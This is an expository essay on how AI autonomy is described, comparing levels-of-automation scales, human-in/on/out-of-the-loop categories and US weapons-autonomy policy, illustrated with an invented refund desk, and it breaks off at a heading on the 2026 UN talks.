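# Continuous and Categorical Models of AI Autonomy

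## What a description of AI autonomy has to capture

AI autonomy is the extent to which an AI system works without people directing, approving or correcting it. There are three competing ways to describe it. The first ranks systems by level, from full human control to full machine control. The second sorts them by the person's role. A person is "in the loop" if the system must wait for their approval, "on the loop" if they watch and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. The third and most recent places systems on continuous scales. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025), for example, uses separate scales for who decides, how much people take part and who answers for the outcome.

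All descriptions of AI autonomy serve a practical need. When a person and an AI system share a task, somebody outside the pair has to know who decides. The manager of a claims office needs to know before she sets staffing levels, a regulator before it allows the arrangement, and a court after a customer has lost money and wants it back. But "who decides?" includes several questions, and two people who answer different ones can describe the same system in opposite terms without either being wrong.

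### Authority, autonomy, agency, capability, accountability

Writers on the subject do not share a vocabulary. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition even of "agent", the usual name for a program that plans a task and carries it out through tools such as a browser or a database. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and choice of tools. Definitions of "autonomy" vary even more. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) traces many current ones to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A traffic light on a fixed timer has no autonomy in that sense, but it has a great deal in the sense that matters to a claims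 manager, because it can run for years without a person touching it.

*Decision authority* is the power to determine what happens, whether held formally or exercised in practice. For example, a constitutional monarch signs every bill into law, but parliament decides what the bills contain. The definition includes both kinds of power because a written procedure records only the formal kind. Engin uses "authority" more narrowly to mean a legitimate entitlement to act or decide, which excludes power exercised without that entitlement.

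*Process autonomy* is how far a system carries out its work without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background of an application and does a high volume of sums unsupervised, so its autonomy is high although it can do very little. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision. Given the same model, tools and request, a developer can make an agent wait for its user at every turn or let it run to the end. The paper's definition allows the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent that consults one before each step has low autonomy by that definition but high process autonomy, which depends only on human involvement.

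*Agency* is a system's capacity to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. A booking form that submits the flight a traveler has typed in has no agency. A system has a good deal of agency if it is told "get me to Oslo by Friday" and then compares routes, picks one and buys the ticket. It keeps that agency even if it asks the traveler before paying. Feng and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. In their example, an agent with many tools that regularly asks for feedback has more agency than a calculator agent but less autonomy.

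Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, define agency as what a system can perceive and affect. Their scale runs from a model that only reasons over the text in front of it to one that makes payments or changes official records. By this definition, an administrator can lower an agent's agency by withdrawing its payment tool, without changing the underlying model. Safin and Balta also separate whether a person must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it, which people often confuse. The first depends on the design of the oversight and the second on the action itself, so requiring a clerk to approve a payment does not make it easier to recover.

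*Capability* is what a system can do, not what it is allowed to do. An employee, for example, may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison as the basis of a governance scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling on what it may do. They then choose how much to permit, according to the risk, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, and who will answer for them. The company rated one of its data-engineering agents at a high level of capability but deliberately held it to a lower level of permission. A benchmark score measures capability, so a regulator cannot use it to determine how much an agent decides in a given office. Capability is also different from agency. A vision model may label objects in photographs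 very accurately and still have no steps to choose.

*Accountability* concerns who must answer for a decision and its results. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A small case from British Columbia has all of these parts. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later told him that the airline did not allow this. QLS Proctor reported that the tribunal rejected an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline had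 to pay $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

In Bovens's terms, the airline was the actor and the tribunal was the forum. The chatbot produced the advice, but the tribunal held the airline accountable for it. One small-claims ruling settles little law, but this one shows that the party accountable for an output can differ from the system that produced it. A description of autonomy that records only one of them will mislead a court.

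### Sorting, ranking, measuring and comparing

A description of autonomy must also take some form, whichever of these things it is about. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the standard account of which conclusions different forms support. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and argued that the rule determines which conclusions the numerals support. He tested this by changing the numerals and checking which conclusions still held.

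Unordered categories only sort things into groups. Stevens gives the example of numbers on football shirts, any two of which can be swapped without losing anything, as long as each player has a different number. A company that groups its AI systems under refunds, scheduling and translation can count the systems in each group and find the largest, but it cannot put the groups in order.

Ordered levels also rank the things they classify. The Mohs scale gives minerals a hardness from 1 to 10, and a mineral at 7 is harder than one at 6. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, equal gaps between the numbers have no physical meaning. Replacing every level *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* is any increasing function, preserves the order and so loses no information.

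That freedom can make averages misleading. Suppose one department runs three AI systems at levels 1, 2 and 5 of some autonomy scale, and another runs three at level 3. The averages are 2.67 and 3, so the second department looks more autonomous. The rule also lets us relabel the top level as 10, because the order stays the same. The averages then become 4.33 and 3, and the first department looks more autonomous, though no system has changed. The medians remain 2 and 3. Stevens did not want to forbid averaging ranks, since it often leads to useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Nobody has shown that the steps between levels of AI autonomy are equal.

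A continuum has no built-in divisions, so a system can stand at any point on it, but it measures distance only if it has a unit. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, and the numbers can be converted only by a formula of the form *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit. Ratios mean nothing on such a scale because its zero is a convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. On a ratio scale, such as length or duration, zero means none of the quantity, the only permitted conversion is *x*′ = *ax*, and "twice as much" makes sense.

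A slider from "human decides" to "AI decides" is continuous, but it can only be used to rank systems until someone defines what a given distance along it means. The share of payments that an agent makes without approval has a unit and a true zero, so 40% is twice 20%. Using that share to measure decision authority, however, requires a separate argument. Engin, who favors continua, acknowledges that validated measures of authority, autonomy and accountability do not yet exist.

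Several dimensions together give each system a profile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. It profiles the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. Profiles can be compared one dimension at a time, but they give an overall ranking only when one system is at least as high as the other on every dimension. The calculator agent and the agent with many tools are each ahead on one dimension, so deciding which is "more autonomous overall" requires weighting the dimensions.

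A score can also weight its components implicitly. For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the strength of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in, and score the result from 0 to 5. Agents that only observe always score 0. For other agents, each step up in strength adds one point, and so does each step from a simulated environment to one where the agent works through people, and then to the physical world. Limited power over physical objects thus scores 3, the same as sweeping power over a simulation. Adding points this way assumes that the steps between ranks are equal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rightly present the scores as rough heuristics and accept that the weighting may need adjustment, but a regulator who received only the final number would not see that caution.

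### One refund desk, three arrangements

We can test these descriptions on an invented example, a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle 2,000 refund claims a day, worth $160,000 in total, or $80 on average. Each claim takes the agent 12 steps. Ten stay inside the retailer's own systems, such as finding the order and checking it against the returns policy, and lead to a recommendation. The other two affect the outside world, because the agent pays the customer and writes to them. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it can look again, but a wrong payment is much harder to correct. Safin and Balta class payments among the actions that are costly to undo.

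Ten clerks work alongside the agent. Each has six hours a day for review, which makes 60 hours in all.

Arrangement A applies in January. The agent may not pay or write until a clerk approves its recommendation. Clerks spend 90 seconds on each claim and overturn 12% of the recommendations, or 240 a day.

By June the retailer has arrangement B. The rule and the clerks' screen haven't changed, and the clerks still approve every claim. But they now spend 5 seconds on each one and overturn 1%, or 20 a day.

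In September the retailer changes the rule, and arrangement C begins. The agent now pays claims under $100 on its own. These make up 85% of the claims and 40% of the money. Clerks approve the rest, again spending 90 seconds on each.

| | A (January) | B (June) | C (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that clerks review each day | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Review time per claim | 90 seconds | 5 seconds | 90 seconds |
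| Total review time each day | 50 hours | 2 hours 47 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| Claims that the agent pays alone | 0 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Value of the claims that the agent pays alone | $0 | $0 | $64,000 |
| Value of the claims that clerks review | $160,000 | $160,000 | $96,000 |

In both January (A) and June (B), the written procedure required a clerk to approve every refund, and a clerk did. But the number of recommendations overturned fell from 240 a day to 20. In September (C), a new rule meant that 1,700 claims a day no longer reached a clerk, while each of the other 300 got eighteen times as long a look as it would have in June. A description of AI autonomy has to capture what changed at each step, including whether the clerks decided less or more in September than in June.

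## Levels of automation

A *level of automation* is a position on a scale from human to machine control that summarizes who decides. Among colleagues who know the scale, saying that the refund agent "is a 5" should be enough to explain what the clerks still have to do. Engineers have built such scales for undersea robots, cars and, most recently, AI agents. The scales differ in where they divide the levels, and for more than a decade some researchers have argued that designers should stop using such scales.

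### From suggesting to acting

The most influential scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, who studied how a person could control an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arm from a distance while a computer did part of the work. They ranked the possible divisions of labor in ten levels:

1. The person does all the deciding and gives the machine a finished instruction.
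2. The machine lists the options.
3. The machine lists the options and recommends one, which the person may ignore.
4. The machine picks one action, and the person carries it out or doesn't.
5. The machine picks an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The machine picks an action, announces it in time for the person to stop it, and otherwise goes ahead.
7. The machine does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
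8. The machine does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The machine does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. The machine also decides whether to do the job at all.

Up to level 4, the machine only suggests, and nothing happens until a person acts. At level 5, the machine carries out the action once a person approves it. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects. If a clerk who reviews payments goes to lunch, the payments wait at level 5 but go through at level 6. At level 7, the person can no longer veto an action, because the machine informs them only after taking it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told.

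### Four functions instead of one job

The ten levels treat a job as a single decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A smoke alarm, for example, automates the first two by detecting smoke and identifying a possible fire, but people decide what to do and do it. A sprinkler system automates all four.

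The model was a design tool. A designer would choose a level of automation for each function and then assess how that choice would affect the performance of the people working with the system. Next, the designer would consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

The two models describe the refund desk differently. On the ten-level scale, arrangement A (January) is at level 5, because the agent pays and writes once a clerk approves. Arrangement C (September) has no single level. The 300 larger claims stay at level 5. The 1,700 claims under $100 move past the veto level, to level 7 if the agent reports every payment to the clerks, or to level 8 if it keeps a log for anyone who asks. A manager who wants one number for September could defend 5, because most of the money still needs a clerk's approval, or 7, because the agent pays most claims without it.

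The four functions give this picture:

| Function | Work at the refund desk | A: all claims | C: claims under $100 | C: other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finding the order | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Analyzing it | Checking the returns policy | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Choosing an action | Settling whether to pay | Agent recommends, clerk approves | Agent | Agent recommends, clerk approves |
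| Carrying it out | Paying and writing to the customer | Agent, after approval | Agent | Agent, after approval |

The new rule in September affected the choice of action and removed the wait before payment. It did not change the gathering and analysis of information, because the agent already did both in January. Level 5 does not guarantee human control, because if the agent finds the wrong order, the clerk sees a recommendation based on that order. If clerks at another retailer look up each order themselves before they approve the agent's recommendation, their desk is also at level 5, even though the clerks in our example may not have checked the order at all.

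Both models represent January and June the same way because they record which party has each function, not how much attention that party gives it. The clerks reviewed claims far faster in arrangement B, but every function stayed with the same party.

Wickens later combined the two models. His short essay in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) uses the phrase "degree of automation". The degree rises when the machine gains authority on the ten-level scale or when automation extends to later functions, such as choosing an action and carrying it out. By this measure, the degree of automation for small claims clearly rose in September. But the measure can't rank two systems when one has more authority and the other automates a later function, unless someone first decides how much each factor counts.

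### Six levels for cars

The best-known levels of automation are the ones for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards organization, first issued them in 2014 as standard J3016. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is a joint international edition, which ISO has since marked for revision.

SAE International's *J3016* (2016) divides up what it calls the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel, so even at its highest level the scale does not specify who picks the destination.

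| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the feature can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: Driver assistance | Person does one, system the other | Person | Person |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4: High automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
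| 5: Full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in what happens when the system breaks down or leaves the conditions it was built for. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 system then has to hand control back to a driver, while a Level 4 system has to bring the car to safety by itself.

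The most important line is between Levels 2 and 3, where SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard, moves the job of monitoring the surroundings from the human driver to the system. The car may move the same way at both levels. A driver who answers email at Level 2 is neglecting the driving, even if the car is steering well, but at Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may therefore look away when the system isn't responsible for watching the road. Mistaking Level 3 for Level 4 is dangerous too, but a Level 3 system at least monitors the road and alerts the driver to take over.

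Carmakers have blurred this line with labels such as "Level 2-Plus", which is not a level in the standard. An interviewee who defended the 2021 revision told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "There are no in-betweens!" The standard is strict because drivers need to know clearly whether to keep watching, even as small improvements let the car do more of the steering.

The levels apply to individual features, not whole cars. One car may have a feature for motorway traffic jams and another for parking, each at its own level. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that a feature may be switched off or unavailable at any given moment. A feature's level therefore means little without its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work, such as one neighborhood in good weather. A Level 4 shuttle confined to a single campus may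 be able to drive on far fewer roads than a Level 3 motorway feature.

Some automated features have no level. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car with emergency braking and no other automation is therefore at Level 0. During that moment, though, the braking system controls what the car does and may override the driver's wishes. Level 0 is thus a reasonable guide to who drives the car but an incomplete account of decision authority.

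Under J3016, a feature's level depends on the role its manufacturer intends to leave to the driver, not on measurement. A prototype intended for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* develops a method for classifying features and notes that classifying one correctly would require the manufacturer's description of its proper use.

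This rule is sensible, since watching a car steer can't establish whether its driver was supposed to be paying attention. But it means that a level describes the roles assigned to the driver and the system, not how well they perform them. A Level 3 feature that works poorly is still Level 3, and a Level 2 feature remains Level 2 even if drivers routinely stop watching the road.

### Five roles for the users of AI agents

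A car's task changes little from one trip to the next, while an AI agent might write code and then book flights. Feng and colleagues therefore define their five levels by what the user does, without specifying a task. They illustrate each level with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared.

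At level 1 the user is an *operator*. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, they divide the work, and she can take over any part of the agent's share.

At level 3 the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her advice and preferences. She can comment and request changes, but she may have no way to edit the work or take control herself. At level 4 she is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, gets stuck or wants to do something consequential. When the report is due, a level 3 agent might ask what she wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm. At level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read the agent's activity log and press an emergency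 off-switch but can't otherwise intervene.

The off-switch is much less selective than the veto at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6. To block one bad payment, a user with only an off-switch has to stop all payments, instead of vetoing that one and letting the rest proceed.

The example uses the same agent at all five levels, which supports the paper's claim that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. This separation means that a more capable model is not necessarily more autonomous, as is often assumed. In practice, capability still limits how much autonomy is useful, because a weak agent left unattended on a difficult task will do bad work.

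These roles don't fit the refund desk well. Before a level 4 agent starts, its user can specify which actions need approval. The retailer specified every payment in January and only the larger ones in September, so both arrangements can count as level 4. The ten-level scale at least separates the small claims from the rest. It is also somewhat unclear who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at a refund desk is arguably the customer, who approves nothing. The roles suit a personal assistant better than an office where one person asks, another approves and a third sets the rules.

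Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. To get one, a developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

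Assigning levels to agents could help developers combine them. A group made up only of level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would wait for instructions. A group made up only of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

Feng and colleagues sketch a test, run in rounds, for certifying an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user begins to help, first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and so on down the levels until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

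This procedure partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on its capability as well as its design. If an agent never asks for anything but does poor work, the test would place it below level 5 because it fails without help, even though its developer designed it to run alone. J3016 avoids this problem by relying on the manufacturer's intent, but that requires trusting the manufacturer's claim. A certificate would need to combine a declared level with a test that the agent stops and asks where the developer claims it will.

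In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to artificial agents of every kind, from a factory arm that repeats fixed motions (L0) to a system that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without human oversight (L5). She places a grammar checker that suggests corrections and waits for approval at L1. She observes that grammar checkers now often correct errors without asking, but still places them at L1. A user who never sees the correction might disagree, since the software is now acting instead of suggesting.

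With so many scales in use, a number on its own means very little. "Level 4" can describe any of these:

| Scale | What "level 4" means |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The machine picks an action, and the person carries it out or doesn't |
| SAE International | The car drives itself in set conditions and needs nobody to take over |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent works alone but stops for approvals and when it gets stuck |
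| Mirsky | The agent works alone all the time within constraints, and a person can override it |

Since ExxonMobil rates capability and permission separately, one of its agents can even have two level numbers at the same time.

### The dispute over levels

Engineers and psychologists were debating levels of automation well before AI agents arrived. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels. The board had reviewed many of the department's studies of levels and found that the studies gave little help to people designing drones and other unmanned systems. The engineer David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the best-known scales, discussed level models with other researchers in a 2018 exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He acknowledged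 serious weaknesses in the models but wanted to improve them, while several researchers who replied to him wanted to replace them.

One complaint is that numbered levels look like equal steps. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the step from 6 to 7 removes the person's veto, while the step from 7 to 8 changes only whether the system reports its actions without being asked. Defenders can fairly answer that a ranking doesn't need equal steps. SAE describes its levels as categorical distinctions, while Parasuraman and colleagues allowed a continuum of levels within each function.

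The Defense Science Board argued that levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades, when autonomy runs continuously from full human control to broad delegation under light supervision. The machine's share of the work may vary continuously, but a line on a scale can still mark a discrete difference, such as whether a clerk still has the chance to stop a payment.

Levels also suggest that the machine gains whatever control the person gives up. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues instead that a design can increase both human control and automation. The retailer's September arrangement doesn't fit a simple trade-off either, because the agent took over the small claims while the clerks looked at the others much more closely than they had in June.

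Wickens, a co-author of the four-function model and one of the defenders, gives this criticism some support. Researchers had long assumed that heavier automation improves routine work but leaves people less ready when the machine fails. In the collection by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens wrote that this trade-off was far from inevitable and that clear displays and good training might soften it. A designer can accept this and still use levels, as long as she doesn't treat the level as the only thing she can change.

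The next difficulty is that one system often works at several levels at once. A drone may hold its course by itself while its operator approves every use of its sensors. The Defense Science Board added that the division of work can change from one phase of a mission to the next, so no single level describes the whole flight. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written simple ladders of automation into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately or in combination, so several airlines concluded that the ladder did not exist and changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

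Defenders of levels have a good reply here, which is to rate something smaller than the whole system. SAE rates single features, and Parasuraman and colleagues rate single functions. The refund desk needs only two ratings in September, one on each side of the $100 limit. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that if every function, feature and situation gets its own scale, each system eventually has a description that fits nothing else. Such a description is accurate but no longer supports general predictions, which were the reason for having levels. How much this matters depends on the number of parts, since two ratings for a refund desk are easy to use but forty for a nuclear plant might not be.

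The objection that has most changed how researchers think about design is that a level describes how work is divided between people and machines but not their *interdependence*, meaning what each side needs from the other to do its part. In the 2018 exchange, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed starting design from these relationships. For each piece of work, a designer would ask who depends on whom, and whether each side can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it when necessary.

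Two refund desks could both be at level 5 but differ in how well the clerk can check the agent's recommendation. One clerk's screen shows the customer's order beside the recommendation, while the other's shows only the recommendation and a button. Both desks rely on the clerk to catch a mistaken order number, but the second clerk has little chance of doing so.

Jamieson and Skraaning faced such questions when they worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. They asked whether operators should deal with many small automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should handle the conversation with the machines or the whole crew should hear it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation.

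Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels in the same exchange. She argued that the level of automation is a basic design choice because it affects how well operators can oversee a system and step in. A list of levels also sets out the options so that researchers can compare them in experiments. Her reply is persuasive about the importance of the choice, but Johnson and his colleagues can also be right, since a designer who has settled on level 5 still has to decide what the clerk will see. Feng and colleagues partly address their point by defining each level by the user's role and asking how user and agent should communicate at each level.

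The Defense Science Board had its own replacement, a framework for examining a design from three angles. The *cognitive echelon view* covers the ranks from the operator who controls one vehicle and its sensors, through the team leader who plans its mission, to the commander who assesses the wider situation. At each rank, the designer decides which mental tasks to assign to the computer, to the person or to both together. The *mission dynamics view* covers the mission from beginning to end, since the best division of work may change with the weather, a new target or the time available to respond.

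The *complex system trades space view* describes five compromises that designers face. The most familiar is between optimality and resilience. A system tuned for expected situations gives more precise results in them but is more likely to break in others. Another is between efficiency and thoroughness in planning, where a machine that saves on computation may commit to the wrong plan. The other three are between central and distributed control, local and global views, and short-term and long-term goals. The board recommended that designers address these compromises openly because every design involves them, often without anyone noticing.

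Applied to the refund desk, this framework would include the manager who set the $100 limit, whom the level scales leave out. A designer using it would also ask whether the same limit should apply in the weeks after Christmas, when the claims may look different. The framework can help designers find gaps in a plan, but it doesn't produce a label that customers could use to compare two products. The board offered it as a starting point for the department to refine.

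The last argument is that experiments have given inconsistent results on whether the level alone predicts how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning examined a well-known analysis that pooled 18 studies, and noted that only four of them had used participants other than students. Those four, together with their own simulator study of licensed nuclear operators, showed no consistent pattern. They accepted that the pooled results could support predictions for simple work. Refund desk work is arguably closer to that than to work in a reactor control room, so the objection is weaker there.

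According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that results from single experiments conflict, but wanted to keep level models because they are "handy" and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He also cited SAE's adoption of levels as a sign of their value, and called for more finely divided models. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not handy in safety-critical work, that dividing a faulty concept more finely won't fix it, and that waiting for a replacement discourages people from looking for one. They seem right that the lack of an alternative is not evidence for a theory. It is a better argument for keeping the levels as a vocabulary, because people who have to describe systems now can't wait for a new one.

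Practitioners are divided too. In 2014 Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, asked a workshop on automated drilling whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. His own group of drilling engineers had discussed them over five or six meetings and decided that they were not "fit for purpose". But the car industry adopted SAE's levels as its common vocabulary. The defender of J3016 who spoke to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering called the standard a convention that could have been different, and added that without it people couldn't even argue about it.

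The drilling engineers and the car industry wanted different things from a scale. An engineer who automates a drilling rig has to work out how dozens of devices and several people will act together, and a level is almost no help with that. A driver has to know whether to keep watching the road, which depends on whether the car is operating at Level 2 or Level 3.

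## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The loop categories classify a system only by what a person can do about its actions. The person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until the person does, *on the loop* if the system can act first but the person can stop it in time, and *out of the loop* otherwise.

By these tests, the person is in the loop at Sheridan and Verplank's levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop at level 7 and above. The refund clerks were in the loop for every claim in January and June. In September they stayed in the loop for the 300 larger claims but were out of it for the 1,700 small ones, because the agent paid those before anyone could object.

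### From control engineering to weapons

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller measures something, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Someone who reads a thermometer and switches the heating on by hand is part of such a loop. Simulation engineers used "human in the loop" for exercises in which a person's actions affect the outcome. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has tested new procedures by having air traffic controllers direct simulated aircraft. Neither use implies that the person has the power to approve what the system does, since a trainee in a flight simulator is in the loop simply because she is flying.

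The modern categories are about permission and depend on time. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, recommend keeping a person in the loop when decisions are far apart, as in planning a trajectory, because the person can then evaluate each recommendation. They suggest putting the person on the loop when human decisions may be too slow, and out of the loop when regular communication is impossible. They describe the person on the loop as receiving updates and giving guidance, but do not mention a power to stop the system. By the test above, someone who could only advise would be out of the loop.

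The roles can also be reversed, with the person acting and the machine stepping in. None of the three categories describes this arrangement. Some F-16 fighters, for example, carry a system that leaves the flying to the pilot until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then takes control and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots.

The categories reached the public through a campaign about weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both on its own, but a human operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, noted that people often sorted robotic weapons this way.

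According to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, critics had until then confused such weapons with drones. The categories separate the two, since a remotely piloted drone may kill people but still has a human in the loop. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, began work in April 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that 117 states agreed that November to hold a first meeting of experts at the UN.

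### The Pentagon draws different lines

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). To engage a target is to use force against it. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the directive's terms with its own and pointed out that this definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, which *Losing Humanity* had treated as a middle category.

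The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Human Rights Watch (2023) described as a revision without radical change. Its classes line up with the loop categories roughly as follows:

| Class in the directive | Who selects the target | Nearest loop category | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | In the loop | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
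| Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon, while an operator can override it | On the loop | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | Weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Where the extra review applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. The defensive exception covers, for example, a supervised system that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles, as long as it targets equipment and not people. Such attacks happen fast, so the supervisors of these weapons may have the least time to intervene, but the exception is defensible because the crew could die if the system waited for a person. The directive does not apply to mines, although a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, which leaves people about as far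 out of the loop as they can be.

None of this requires a person in the loop to approve each strike. The directive's general rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment hours before an attack, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. The weapon must then finish within the time and area the commander intended, break off, or get further input from an operator. Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that the 2023 version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

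A person in the loop doesn't guarantee appropriate judgment either, since a gunner may have as little to go on as the refund clerk who saw only a recommendation and a button. To address this, the directive separately requires clear feedback on what the system is doing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Because "appropriate" has no fixed minimum, it can suit both a missile defense and an armed drone, but an outsider can't easily establish that a weapon has fallen short of it.

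Officials sometimes describe the policy in stricter terms. In June 2026 the Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revealed that the Pentagon had changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to the new text, today's human-in-the-loop systems will give way to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

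On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on September 3. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, though the department may have one it has not released.

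The memorandum indicates what a revision might contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A person on the loop would meet that definition, and so might someone who only corrects mistakes after they have caused harm. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the revision should tighten the directive's definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones.

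### The UN talks of 2026

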